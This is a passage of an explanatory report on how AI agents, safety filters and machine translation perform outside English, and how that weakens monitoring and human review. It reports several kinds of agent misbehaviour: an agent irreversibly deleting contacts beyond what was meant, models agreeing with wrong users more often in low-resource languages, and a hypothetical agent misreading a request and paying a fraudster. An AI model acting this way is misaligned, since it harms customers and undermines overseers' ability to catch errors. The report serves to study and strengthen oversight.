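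Counting the best of three attempts is generous, because a customer usually gets one. The gap for Claude Opus 4.7 was 14.0 points on single attempts and 17.5 points when it had to succeed all three times. Outside English it could still do most of the tasks, but less reliably. An operator who tries a few tasks in a new language and repeats the ones that fail could easily miss the drop in reliability.

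Some of the gap comes from the test. For Claude Opus 4.7, Caciolai and colleagues attributed 55% of the gap to the agent's own mistakes, 35% to translation errors in the tasks and 10% to the checker rejecting good work. An AI system classified the failures, and human annotators agreed with it on 128 of the 140 they sampled. If the same shares apply to the 14-point gap on single attempts, the agent's mistakes account for about 8 points.

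Some of these translation errors would still cause trouble in real use. One task asked the agent to "delete my contact from the US" when the phone held two American contacts. In English, the agent asked which one to delete. In Mandarin, Japanese and Indonesian, which do not require speakers to distinguish one contact from several, it deleted both. Caciolai and colleagues classed this as a translation error, but a Japanese speaker might well phrase the request that way, and the deletion was irreversible.

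Larger models do not remove the gap between English and other languages. Across four sizes of an earlier model, Qwen 3.5, the gap in single-attempt scores grew from 8.1 points for the smallest to 12.7 for the largest. The larger models also scored higher overall, so the gap was smaller in relative terms. The average score outside English was about 55% of the English score for the smallest model and about 60% for the largest.

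### More looking up and fewer changes

Caciolai and colleagues also examined the tool calls of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Kimi 2.6. Some calls only look things up, such as searching emails, while others change something, such as sending a message or deleting a contact. Outside English, the share of calls that changed something fell for all three agents, from 32.1% to 29.9% for Claude Opus 4.7, from 30.5% to 28.1% for GPT-5.4 and from 29.3% to 28.0% for Kimi 2.6.

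These shifts look small partly because they are averages. If an agent searches more in one task and less in another, the two changes cancel out in the totals. The difference in the mix of tools between English and the other languages was four to nine times as large when measured task by task as it was in the totals. A dashboard that shows only each tool's total use would hide most of this difference from an operator.

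The most common failure outside English was making the wrong number of changes. This error accounted for 10.6 points of the 17.0-point rise in Claude Opus 4.7's failure rate, and faulty messages or answers accounted for 6.2. The pattern was similar for GPT-5.4 and Kimi 2.6. Mistakes in details, such as who was invited to a meeting, hardly increased. However, the researchers classified each run by the first check it failed, so a run with too many changes may have contained other errors.

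Counting actions can also make an agent look worse than it is. In one task, the agent left a guest off a calendar event, then deleted the event and created it again correctly. The final calendar was correct, but the checker failed the run because it contained an extra action.

### Comparing sequences of actions

An agent may act differently when it gets the same English task twice, so a difference between an English run and a Hindi run doesn't prove that language caused it. Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram (2026), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, measured this variation first. They collected 2.38 million runs from eight models in 41 languages. The models had to write each step in a fixed format, choosing from five tools with names such as Translate, Search and Calc, so that a program could extract the sequence of actions. No tools actually ran, so the study shows what the models tried to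 do but not how they would have reacted to the results.

The researchers ran every task twice in each language and scored how similar two sequences of actions were, with 1 meaning identical. Let $I_{\text{within}}$ be the average similarity of two runs in the same language, and $I_{\text{cross}}$ the average similarity of two runs in different languages. The share of a model's usual consistency that survives a change of language is then

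$$\tilde{I} = \frac{I_{\text{cross}}}{I_{\text{within}}}$$

Their main result comes from four open-weight models, which anyone can download, run with sampling switched off. Sampling is the random choice among likely next words, so switching it off makes a model's output more repeatable. On average, two runs in the same language had a similarity of 0.84 and two runs in different languages had a similarity of 0.61, a ratio of 0.72. The four models differed in size and training, but their ratios all fell between 0.71 and 0.73. Smaller models varied more.

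The importance of the baseline is clearest for Sarvam-M, a model developed for Indian languages. With sampling on, its similarity was 0.59 across languages and only 0.63 between two runs in the same language, so most of the variation had nothing to do with language. The cross-language figure alone might have suggested a large effect. Switching sampling off made the effect of language visible, because the within-language figure rose to 0.86 and the cross-language figure only to 0.62.

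The 72% figure includes similarity that arises by chance, so it is not the share of steps that were the same. With only five tools to choose from, even sequences from unrelated tasks scored above 0.5. When Mukherjee and colleagues corrected for this, the share retained fell to about a fifth of the reported level. The evidence that language changes what agents do is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any single estimate of how much it changes.

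One cause is that the models work through English. In the five tests adapted from public collections, the models used the Translate tool more than any other. About 99% of the characters in their reasoning were plain Latin letters, digits and punctuation, even when the task was in Devanagari, Tamil or Odia script. When the researchers removed Translate and adjusted for sequence length, the three models that had relied on it most produced sequences that were less alike across languages. Telling two of the models to reason in the language of the task had almost no effect, and each wrote its reasoning in a non-Latin script less than 1% of the time.

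English reasoning may help a reviewer who reads only English, but translation can also introduce errors that no English test would reveal. In the refund case, the agent might mistranslate the customer's sentence as permission to pay the repairer and then make the payment. A reviewer who saw only the agent's English translation would find the payment consistent with it.

### Customer service in Southeast Asian languages

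The closest test to the refund case is *SEATauBench* (Nguyen, Adila and colleagues, 2026). Three agents handled requests to a retailer, an airline and a phone company, with another AI model playing the customer. The researchers changed the language of one part of the setting at a time, using Filipino, Indonesian, Mandarin, Thai and Vietnamese.

| What was not in English | Average success rate |
|---|---|
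| Nothing | 62% |
| The conversation | 61% |
| The descriptions of the tools | 55% |
| The conversation, tools, company policies and database | 51% |

Nguyen and colleagues caution that the figure for tool descriptions is not fully comparable with the others because it covers fewer agents. Still, the small loss in the second row is encouraging for a retailer that keeps its policies and records in English. The refund case is probably harder than that row suggests, because the repairer's report is also in Telugu.

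Results again varied widely around the average. Qwen3-235B completed 58% of the retail tasks in English, but only about 25% when everything was in another language. In every setting, the agents' most common errors were leaving out a required action, breaking the company's rules and misreading the request. Across models and types of business, English scores predicted average success in the other languages well, but they were less reliable for predicting whether an agent would succeed every time, especially in Thai.

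Some agents also slipped back into English as a conversation went on. Late in the conversation, the share of the agent's turns in the wrong language rose to about 12% with English tools and policies, and to about 7% when everything was in the customer's language. Most of these turns were in English. Filipino conversations had the most English, which made up 11% of the agent's turns on average with English tools and policies. Filipino speakers often mix in English themselves, so some of this may be natural.

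This drift in language explained less than 1% of the variation in how consistently agents succeeded, so it is not a useful sign that a task is going wrong. It can still disrupt oversight if a company chooses the filter or reviewer based on the language of the first message, because later turns may be in a different one.

### Why safety training may not carry over

The tests so far mostly concern ordinary requests, but agents also have to refuse harmful ones. Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text, a stage called pre-training, and then on examples and ratings of good and bad answers, including refusals. Most of the material in this second stage is in English. Refusals carry over to Telugu if the model represents a harmful request in Telugu much as it represents the English equivalent. If the two representations differ, the model may understand the Telugu request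 well enough to answer it but not recognise that it should refuse.

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies, most of which attributed weaker safety in these languages to uneven pre-training. In one of these studies, safety training mainly helped in languages that were already well represented in the pre-training text. Models also tend to split words in poorly represented scripts into many fragments, which makes their meaning harder to capture. Another study found that teaching a model a new language could weaken its existing safety behaviour even when the new text was harmless. A company that adapts a model to Telugu therefore needs to retest the model's refusals in both English and Telugu.

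Some harms are local, so training in English may not have covered them. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a study in which a model answering in Hausa recommended toxic local products as safe for people.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, measured how much of the English refusal signal appeared inside models when prompts were in Amharic, Hausa, Swahili or Twi. They defined the signal as the average difference in a model's internal activity between harmful and harmless English prompts. The models had 7 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. In most combinations of model and language, the signal was under 10% of its English level, and in several it was slightly negative. The exception was Swahili in a Llama model, at about 27%. Rewriting the prompts to suit local ways of speaking changed these figures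 by only a few percentage points.

The measurements do not show how often the models would have answered the harmful prompts, and larger models may know these languages much better. Lemofouet and colleagues also describe a study that found a shared refusal signal across languages. Oppong and colleagues argue that earlier evidence of this kind relied heavily on literal translations and on languages with more resources, which could explain the disagreement.

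Safety training is also meant to stop models from agreeing with users who are wrong. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested six models of 7 to 24 billion parameters in 38 languages. Each model was given two prepared replies to a user's opinion, one agreeing and one disagreeing or declining, and the study recorded which reply the model rated as more probable. Models favored the agreeing reply 11 to 36 points more often in languages almost absent from their later training, such as Khmer, Lao and Burmese, than in well-resourced ones. The increase was about as large on dangerous topics as on harmless ones.

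If an agent behaved the same way, it might accept a customer's false claim to a refund more readily in Khmer than in English. But the models in this test did not write their own replies, so a model with very poor Khmer may have preferred one of the prepared replies because of the reply's wording rather than its stance on the claim.

### Separating the causes of unsafe answers

A model may give more unsafe answers in one language because it is less safe in that language, because the requests are harder to handle there, or because translation changed the requests' meaning. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, using a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of questions together. They tested 61 model configurations, each a model with particular sampling settings, on 315 requests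 in ten languages. Each configuration answered every request ten times in each language, giving 1.9 million answers in total.

They modelled the chance that model $j$ answers request $i$ safely in language $L$ as

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The model's general safety is $\theta_j$, and $\delta_{jL}$ is how much safer or less safe it is in language $L$ than in English. The request's difficulty is $\beta_i$, meaning how hard it is to handle safely in English. The language changes the difficulty of all requests by $\gamma_L$, and $\tau_{iL}$ is any extra difficulty of this request in this language. The slope $\alpha_i$ is how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones. If $\alpha_i$ is 1 and the expression in square brackets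 equals 2, the chance of a safe answer is 0.88. If a bad translation adds 1 to $\tau_{iL}$, the chance falls to 0.73.

Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in $\tau$, though the most extreme cases included six severe mistranslations, such as a phrase about stealing a car that became one about warming it up. Swahili and Javanese had the largest shares of requests that were unusually hard for the models to handle safely. The models were also more likely in low-resource languages to answer the same request safely on one attempt and unsafely on another, so testing each request once can give a misleading result.

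The same study contains strong evidence that the least safe language varies by model and is sometimes English. Of the 61 configurations, 22 gave unsafe answers most often in English, including every configuration of the Grok and DeepSeek models and two of the five Claude ones. Grok models averaged 22.0% unsafe answers in English and 12.3% in Bengali. A second set of requests produced a similar pattern in 22 of 53 configurations, though partly in different models. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese on the first set. An operator therefore has to test its own model to find out in which languages it is less safe.

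A model can also seem safe because it has not understood the request. Zhang and colleagues checked for this in the Grok models and found signs of incomprehension in only 2.2% of answers. After they corrected for it, the rate of unsafe answers was still 6 to 9 percentage points higher in English than in the low-resource languages, so incomprehension does not explain the reversal.

The problem may be greater for agents, which must complete several steps to do harm. In the study by Mukherjee and colleagues, one model made no tool calls in about a fifth of its runs on the hardest type of task, and these failures were concentrated in low-resource Indian languages. An agent that does nothing will pass a test for harmful actions. If the operator later switches to a model that understands the language better, the earlier result does not show that the new agent will refuse.

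Operators could choose a model more easily if developers published their agent and safety results by language. Caciolai and colleagues report that the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI's account of its tests of the model, gives no multilingual results. They add that tests of leading agents outside English mostly consist of single questions about knowledge. Anthropic lists multilingual work among the areas in which it tested Claude Opus 5. A general language score of this kind can't show whether an agent working in Telugu sends the right number of payments.

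### Alarms based on English runs

Suppose the retailer wants an alarm for runs with unusually many tool calls. Its English runs average 10 calls with a standard deviation of 2, and it sets the alarm at 14, which about 2% of ordinary runs exceed. These numbers are invented, but Caciolai and colleagues measured the following differences between languages. GPT-5.4 made 41% more calls in Hindi than in English. An increase of that size would raise the retailer's average to 14.1, and about half of all ordinary runs would set off the alarm. Claude Opus 4.7 made 23% fewer calls in Portuguese than in English. That would lower the average to 7.7, and a typical run with six extra calls would not set off the alarm.

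Adjusting the threshold for each language would fix the false alarms, but the number of calls may still be a poor sign of failure. Where Claude Opus 4.7 did worse outside English, it made 11 fewer calls on average than in the matching English runs, which suggests it stopped too early. An alarm for too many calls would miss these failures. GPT-5.4's extra calls were no more common in tasks where its performance dropped than in other tasks.

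Rules about the order of actions have a similar weakness. If the agent never translates anything in English runs, a monitor that learned from those runs may treat a translation step as suspicious and flag ordinary Telugu conversations. Reviewers who see many of these false alarms may start to dismiss flags, including the one for the payment to the repairer.

The obvious remedy is to compare Telugu runs with other Telugu runs, much as Mukherjee and colleagues compared each model with itself. The retailer would need enough Telugu conversations to do this, and someone who reads Telugu would have to check that the agent handled them properly. Without that check, if the agent has been misreading Telugu customers since launch, the misreadings will be part of the baseline and look normal.

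## Automatic filters that choose what a reviewer sees

Filters check the text of single messages, unlike alarms on tool calls, which are triggered by an agent's actions. Reviewers often open only the conversations a filter flags, so they cannot correct what it misses.

### From text to flag

A filter splits a message into tokens (words or fragments of words), and a model turns them into a score, usually between 0 and 1. Many recent filters are language models trained to answer "safe" or "unsafe", and the score is the probability of "unsafe". The operator chooses a threshold, and the system blocks messages that score above it or sends them to the review queue. Nobody looks at the rest. A lower threshold catches more harmful messages but also sends more harmless ones to reviewers, who can read only a limited number a day.

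Some filters check the user's messages, some the AI system's replies, and some both. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a filter from the company Astroware AI that checks only what goes into the model. The filter doesn't inspect tool calls or follow an agent through its run, which is left to models that judge whole trajectories.

An operator could also run such a filter over uploaded files, including the repairer's report. HaloGuard processes at most 1,200 tokens at a time, so its makers suggest splitting longer texts into overlapping windows and flagging the whole text if any window looks unsafe. Each extra window increases the chance of a false alarm. If each harmless window had an independent 5% chance of being flagged, a harmless report of four windows would be flagged about 19% of the time. The same report may need more windows in Telugu than in English, because models tend to split Telugu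 words into more tokens.

Checking the replies may not help much either. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested filters on prompts and replies in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. When a harmless prompt came with a harmful reply, Meta's LlamaGuard-3 8B misjudged the pair more than 99% of the time, often passing both as safe. The refund case also pairs an honest request with a harmful result.

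### One threshold, two languages

Suppose a filter applies the same threshold to 100,000 messages in each of two languages, and 1% of the messages in each language are harmful. All the numbers are invented.

| | Well-served language | Poorly served language |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| False-positive rate | 2% | 8% |
| Harmful messages flagged | 900 | 500 |
| Harmful messages missed | 100 | 500 |
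| Harmless messages flagged | 1,980 | 7,920 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 31% | 6% |

As in the smaller example earlier, reviewers in the second language get more false alarms, and more harm gets past the filter. Having a limited number of reviewers makes this worse. If reviewers can read 2,880 flags in each language, they can read every flag in the first but only about a third of the 8,420 in the second. If they picked those flags at random, they would see about 171 of the 1,000 harmful messages in that language.

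Researchers often summarise a filter's performance with the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 scores, given here on a scale from 0 to 100, depend on the share of test messages that are harmful. On a test where half the messages are harmful, the filter in the example would score 94 in the first language and 63 in the second. On the messages in the table, it would score 46 and 11. A filter with a high published score can therefore still give reviewers a queue full of false alarms.

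A single threshold can work badly in a new language for two reasons. The filter may still rank harmful messages above harmless ones but score all of them lower or higher than it would in English, and a different threshold fixes that. Or its scores may no longer separate harmful messages from harmless ones, and then no threshold will help much.

SEA-SafeguardBench contains examples of both. One part consists of requests for content that breaks local norms, written in English and then translated by professionals. Tasawong and colleagues used AUPRC, a score that averages precision over all possible thresholds, to measure how well each filter ranked these prompts. Google's ShieldGemma 9B averaged 52.2 on the English versions and 54.4 on the translations, so its ranking was no worse. But at a fixed threshold its F1 fell from 45.4 to 36.8, and its false-positive rate fell from 9.6% to 3.1%. It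 flagged too few of the translated prompts, and a lower threshold might recover much of the loss.

LlamaGuard-4 12B did the opposite on the prompts about Singapore. Its false-positive rate was 11.0% in English and 90.2% in Tamil. Based on the published scores, it flagged about 37 of the 215 prompts when they were in English and 196 when they were in Tamil. It also ranked the prompts less accurately in Tamil, with AUPRC falling from 40.8 to 28.4, so a higher threshold would solve only part of the problem.

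Many operators would start from the usual default threshold of 0.5, but ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B had their best F1 at around 0.1. *HaloGuard 1.0* sets a separate threshold for each type of harm, but not for each language. Setting thresholds by language would require labelled examples in every language, which an operator could get from native-speaker audits.

### Three ways to cover many languages

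The simplest approach is to translate every message into English and use an English filter. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), by researchers at Meta and two universities, tested this on comments that people had written and labelled in 17 languages, including Telugu. For each language, the researchers compared the best combination of translation system and English filter with the best filter applied to the original text. Translation did better in 13 of 16 languages when the other filter had not been trained on similar data, and in 3 of 7 when it had.

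The comparison favoured translation, which had more combinations to choose from, but translation still won in 12 of 16 languages when both sides used the same multilingual filter. Translation helped most in languages with plenty of web text and good translation systems, which is a larger problem for overseers. Some language models also refused to translate abusive comments, leaving the English filter with nothing useful to score. Extra training in translation reduced these refusals but could also make detection less accurate in low-resource languages. A mistranslation can mislead the filter as well as the reviewer. For example, an English filter applied to Facebook's translation of the Burmese call to kill Muslims would have scored a harmless sentence about a rainbow.

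Developers can instead translate the training examples once and run the filter on each message in its original language. Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *PolyGuard*, trained filters for 17 languages on 1.47 million machine-translated examples and 430,000 from real conversations with AI systems. Their best filter had an F1 of 87.1 on a test that was also translated from English.

Its recall varied much more on separately collected harmful text. It found 85.3% and 83.5% of the harmful texts in two English collections and 84.3% in a Portuguese one, but 65.2% in a Ukrainian one and only 46.5% of toxic Thai tweets. Thai was a training language, unlike Ukrainian, so including a language in the training data did not guarantee good recall. The collections also differ in content and labelling, and results on abusive tweets may not apply to dangerous requests to an AI system. Still, an older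 filter, Aegis-Defensive, found 67.3% of the toxic Thai tweets, so some of those this filter missed were detectable.

On a set of adversarial prompts, the PolyGuard filter's F1 score fell from 94.1 in English to 88.6 when the prompts mixed several languages, while MD Judge's fell from 91.2 to 50.0. But Kumar and colleagues did not extend PolyGuard to low-resource languages because they lacked good enough models to prepare the data.

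The remaining approach relies on related languages. Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, started with a model already trained on text in 100 languages. They translated the same prompts into all 100, recorded how the model represented them, and sorted the languages into eight groups with similar representations. They then trained the filter on translated examples in 13 languages, at least one from each group, and relied on the model to apply what it learned to the other 87. Telugu is in the same group as Hindi and Tamil, which were both training languages.

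The table gives F1 scores for the larger version of CREST in English and in six languages it was not trained on. All the non-English tests are machine translations.

| Language | Average of six tests | Aegis 2.0 test | JBB-Behaviors test |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 86.3 | 85.2 | 78.1 |
| Javanese | 86.3 | 82.2 | 74.9 |
| Marathi | 85.6 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| Thai | 84.7 | 79.8 | 68.6 |
| Sinhala | 84.1 | 82.4 | 72.7 |
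| Hausa | 83.9 | 78.3 | 71.5 |
| Icelandic | 82.6 | 78.0 | 74.4 |

CREST's average score across the six tests drops very little in a new language, but its losses are larger on the two tests that include harmless prompts, Aegis 2.0 and JBB-Behaviors. The other four contain only harmful prompts, so a filter that flagged everything would score 100 on them. If half of the prompts in JBB-Behaviors are harmful, flagging everything would score about 67 on that test, barely less than CREST scored in Thai.

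Training on a related language helped, but more in Hindi's group than in Chinese's. Bansal and Mishra trained one version only on Hindi and another only on Chinese. In Hindi's group, the Hindi version scored 86.3 and the Chinese version 82.7, while in Chinese's group their scores differed by less than a point. For Sindhi, training on Hindi worked as well as training on Sindhi (86.1 against 85.6). This is encouraging for an operator with no Sindhi examples, though both versions were trained and tested on translations.

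### When the script alone raises the score

HaloGuard's makers trained their filter on translated examples in 46 languages, including Telugu. For an early version, they translated only the harmful examples, so nearly all the training text in non-Latin scripts was harmful. The filter learned to treat the script itself as a sign of danger, and it flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. Such a filter would score very well on a test made up only of harmful Chinese messages, despite this error.

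The makers solved this by translating harmless examples as well as harmful ones into every language, so that the script alone no longer predicted the label. The harmless examples were counterparts they had already written for each type of harmful request. Each kept the topic and much of the vocabulary but changed the purpose, such as a question about the history of a weapon instead of a request to build one.

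*HaloGuard 1.0* calls the fix "only partial". These are the results for the two versions of the filter, which have 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters.

| Language group | False-positive rate, 0.8B | Recall, 0.8B | False-positive rate, 4B | Recall, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 99.7% | 16.1% | 99.7% |
| European | 16.2% | 99.0% | 12.7% | 98.7% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 98.6% | 17.6% | 98.1% |
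| Arabic script | 22.9% | 98.0% | 17.8% | 97.4% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 91.3% | 52.6% | 88.0% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 94.2% | 60.7% | 90.7% |

The group names are probably broader than the set of languages tested. The overall averages are arithmetically correct only if the languages are the 17 in PolyGuard's test set, which includes one Indian language, Hindi, and one Southeast Asian language, Thai. If so, the last two rows cover only Hindi and Thai, and the table has no result for Telugu.

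The solution seems to have worked for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, where false-positive rates are now close to the English rate. In Hindi, the smaller version still flagged about two-thirds of the harmless prompts. At that rate, if 1,000 of 100,000 messages were harmful, the filter would flag nearly 69,000 messages, and about 1.4% of those flags would be correct. Ordinary customer messages are probably easier than these prompts, since the same filter averaged a false-positive rate of 4.3% on other English tests. But it would need to improve greatly before a review team could use its Hindi flags.

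The HaloGuard paper attributes the problem to limited training data and says that the Indic and Southeast Asian groups had the smallest shares of harmful examples. But its own figures show that harmful examples made up 28.7% of the Indic data and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian data, compared with 25.4% of the Chinese, Japanese and Korean data and 26.7% of the European data. The cause is therefore still unclear. LlamaGuard-4's 90% false-positive rate in Tamil seems to come from the same shortcut, but nobody has shown that it does.

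Translated training data also gets harder to check as languages get less common. HaloGuard used a second AI model to confirm that each harmful example had kept its meaning. In a trial with Amharic, this model rejected 29 of 30 translations that a manual review found accurate, so HaloGuard switched the check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. In Swahili, a translation model's refusal ended up in the data, labelled as a harmless message.

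The makers instructed their translation models to write each language in its required script, such as Devanagari rather than Latin letters for Hindi, and every translated example is in a single language. A filter trained on these translations has had little exposure to romanized or mixed Telugu, so the customer's message about the mixer poses a further problem.

### Tests translated from English

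Filters trained on translated examples tend to score misleadingly well on translated tests, because both contain the clean, standard sentences that translation systems produce. Translated tests also keep the topics of the English original. Kumar and colleagues copied their labels from English too, and when people checked 50 examples per language, they found that translation rarely changed whether a text counted as harmful. The labels themselves were the larger weakness, since agreement between annotators was only 0.46, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

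For another part of SEA-SafeguardBench, native speakers wrote safe and harmful prompts about 1,338 local topics, such as festivals, landmarks and public figures. Most filters did well on these prompts. The larger PolyGuard-Qwen filter had an AUPRC of 98.6 on the English versions and 94.9 on the local-language versions. So prompts written by native speakers are not necessarily harder for filters, at least when their intent is obvious.

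The filters did much worse on the requests for content that breaks local norms. PolyGuard-Qwen scored 53.8 on them in English and 41.0 in the local languages, and the average filter scored about 36 points lower than on the other local prompts, in both English and the local languages. Part of this drop comes from the metric, because the AUPRC of a filter that guesses at random equals the share of harmful prompts, which is lower in this set. The rest suggests that the filters lack local knowledge, which better translation would not supply.

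Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026), in *SEA-Guard*, tried to teach filters about local culture by training them on examples about food, religion, politics and customs. Language models wrote about 870,000 examples per language, and 32 native speakers each checked 100 of them. About 8% were poor in both writing and labelling, mostly in Burmese, where the text sometimes slipped into Thai or English. The largest SEA-Guard filter scored 61.7 on the hard requests in local languages, compared with 41.0 for PolyGuard-Qwen. Its advantage over the best competitor was small, since ShieldGemma 27B reached 59.4 without this training. The same research group built both the filter and the test, which may also have raised the filter's score.

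Tests by native speakers are often small. For *LionGuard 2* (2025), speakers of Chinese, Malay and Tamil wrote 391 cases designed to be difficult. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety classified 72.6% of them correctly, and LionGuard 2 classified 70.6% correctly. With so few cases, the two-point gap could easily be due to chance, and results for a single language are even less certain.

Native speakers don't always agree on whether a prompt is safe. Annotators for SEA-SafeguardBench, for example, were divided over criticism of Thailand's royal family. Tasawong and colleagues labelled prompts without a clear majority "sensitive". A useful filter would give these prompts middling scores, so that an operator could send them to someone who knows the country. The three filters the researchers examined mostly gave them scores near 0 or 1, which should be reserved for clear cases.

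## Reviewing transcripts through machine translation

Once a filter has flagged a conversation, a reviewer who doesn't know the language will probably read it in machine translation, which can be badly wrong. In a post that Reuters dates to August 2017, a Facebook user wrote in Burmese, "Kill all the kalars that you see in Myanmar", using an insult for the Rohingya, and added that none of them should be left alive. Facebook's tool translated the post into English as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar."

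Facebook replied that it used a different system to detect hate speech, so the bad translation may not have affected its filters. But the translation would have misled any reviewer who relied on it. The translated sentence, though odd, is grammatical and has no hint of violence, so a reviewer with a thousand items to check would have had little reason to stop at it.

### How well systems now translate less common languages

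Translation systems have improved a great deal since then, especially in the number of languages they cover. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of Meta systems for more than 1,600 languages. By its measure, the number of languages that models understand "sufficiently well" has risen from about 200 to over 400. More than a thousand of the languages the new systems cover still fall below that standard.

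Models usually translate from a rare language better than into it. The Meta systems give usable, or at least non-trivial, results from 1,600 languages but into only about 1,200. This helps overseers, who mostly need translation from the unfamiliar language into their own. However, Alastruey and colleagues note that large text collections contain too much formal and religious writing and too little dialect and colloquial language. These collections lack text such as a customer's complaint in romanized Telugu about a mixer.

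*BURMESE-SAN* (Aung, Montalan and colleagues, 2026) presents a Burmese test for language models, built with native speakers, that includes 850 sentences for translation in each direction. Newer models did substantially better than older ones, as did models with extra training in Southeast Asian languages. The native speakers also had to redo the Burmese side of a widely used set of test sentences because the existing translations were poor, so older Burmese scores based on that set may be unreliable.

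Machine translation quality can differ greatly between two languages from the same region. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation*, Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra (2026) asked people to rate translations from English into these two West African languages on a five-point scale. Hausa translations scored between 4.0 and 4.5, and Fongbe translations between 1.0 and 2.2. GPT-4o did best in Hausa and Gemini in Fongbe, so an operator can't choose a translation system for one language by its results in another. Overseers need translation into English, which is probably easier, but the gap between the two languages may well remain.

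### Errors that mislead reviewers

Average quality is a rough guide for a reviewer, because one wrong sentence can decide a case. Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, cite a 2019 study of how Google Translate handled discharge instructions, the notes that emergency departments give to patients going home. Most sentences were accurate, but 2% of the Spanish ones and 8% of the Chinese ones carried a risk of significant harm. If such errors occur independently, the chance that a ten-sentence note contains at least one is

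$$1 - 0.98^{10} = 0.18 \ \text{(Spanish)} \qquad 1 - 0.92^{10} = 0.57 \ \text{(Chinese)}$$

These rates are old, and current systems should do better. But even if only 0.5% of sentences were misleading, 26% of 60-sentence conversations would contain at least one.

Omissions are especially hard to notice because the English shows no gap. If the translation of the repairer's report leaves out the line about the bank account, the reviewer sees an ordinary report on a broken mixer.

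Negation can depend on a few letters. In the customer's message, "pani cheyatledu" means "doesn't work", and the negative is in the ending "-ledu". A system that misreads this ending, or doesn't recognise the spelling, might translate the phrase as "the mixer works". The customer would then seem to want a refund for a working mixer.

Threats and insults often use slang or unusual spellings. Aung and colleagues kept distorted spellings in the hate speech part of their test because people in Myanmar use them to get past filters. The same spellings can make a translation system fail. Mistranslation can also make a harmless post look dangerous. *Fluency Over Adequacy* (Martindale and Carpuat, 2018) reports that Israeli police wrongly arrested a Palestinian man in October 2017 because of an inaccurate Facebook translation.

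In cases about money, the names, the amounts and the small words that connect them matter most. *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality* (Zouhar, Novák and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from customer service, in which the question "Why was I not able to make a payment by mobile?" became a question about paying *for* a mobile when translated into Czech. A reviewer can compare the digits of an account number with the original in any language, but can't check the words that identify whose account it is in the same way.

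Some output has no basis in the original, which researchers call hallucination. Neural translation systems, which learn from examples instead of following written rules, are prone to it when they were trained on little text in a language or on a topic. Large language models have the same weakness. Facebook's rainbow sentence is close to a hallucination, since little of the original survived except the name of the country.

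### Why fluent errors are hard to see

Researchers distinguish a translation's fluency (how natural it sounds) from its adequacy (how well it keeps the sense of the original). Someone who reads only the translation can judge its fluency at once, but discovers that it is inadequate only if the error leads to an obvious contradiction or somebody tells them.

Martindale and Carpuat studied how clumsy translations and smooth but wrong ones affect readers' trust. They showed 89 people in the United States five translated news passages. After rating their trust in each passage, participants saw a human translation and could revise the rating. The fourth passage was good for one group, clumsy for another, and smooth but wrong for the third. People reacted strongly to the clumsy translation and were much less concerned about the wrong one, even though they had just seen the correct version. The study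 was a pilot with only one passage of each kind. Distrusting the clumsy passage was also reasonable, since about half of otherwise attentive readers misunderstood it.

The same paper found 434 fluent but misleading passages (0.99%) among 43,911 that systems had produced for a 2016 translation competition. Neural systems were then starting to replace older ones, and their output was more fluent. Greater fluency has generally made reviewing easier, but readers now see less of the clumsy English that used to signal that the meaning might be wrong too.

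### What people do when they can read only the translation

*Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington, D.C. A fictional Spanish speaker had lost something there, and participants retraced her steps using four short Spanish messages with English translations. For each message, they rated the translation and chose which of two photographs matched the place described. The second and third translations contained errors. In one, "Pisé letras y señales de muchos idiomas" ("I stepped on letters and signs in many languages") became "Write letters and signs of many languages". This suggested a wall of sticky notes, but the original message described a decorated floor.

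The 63 participants with no Spanish did not detect any type of error. They even missed awkward English that other English speakers had noticed when the researchers checked the study material. The 353 with some Spanish noticed awkward wording but not changes of meaning, and only the 36 with good Spanish noticed both. When an error changed the meaning, participants with no Spanish or only some chose the wrong photograph more often.

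Participants with less Spanish were less confident in their choices, so they did not just assume that the translations were right. Xiao and colleagues conclude that people relied on bad translations because they had no strategy for checking them. After participants lost points because of an error, more of them tried comparing the English with the Spanish, but this didn't work for people who knew little Spanish. A general warning that translations may be wrong would therefore do little to help a reviewer who already suspects this and has no way to check. The museum task was short and nothing was at stake, but participants learned after every choice whether they had been right, which reviewers rarely do.

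*Improving MT-enabled Triage Performance with Multiple MT Outputs* (Martindale and Carpuat, 2025) tested trained reviewers on a task unusually close to an overseer's work. Twenty-six analysts from a US intelligence agency, all used to sorting foreign texts through machine translation, read 61 Persian comments from news sites. They decided whether each comment was relevant to a topic, which group or country it concerned, and whether its author was for or against that group or country.

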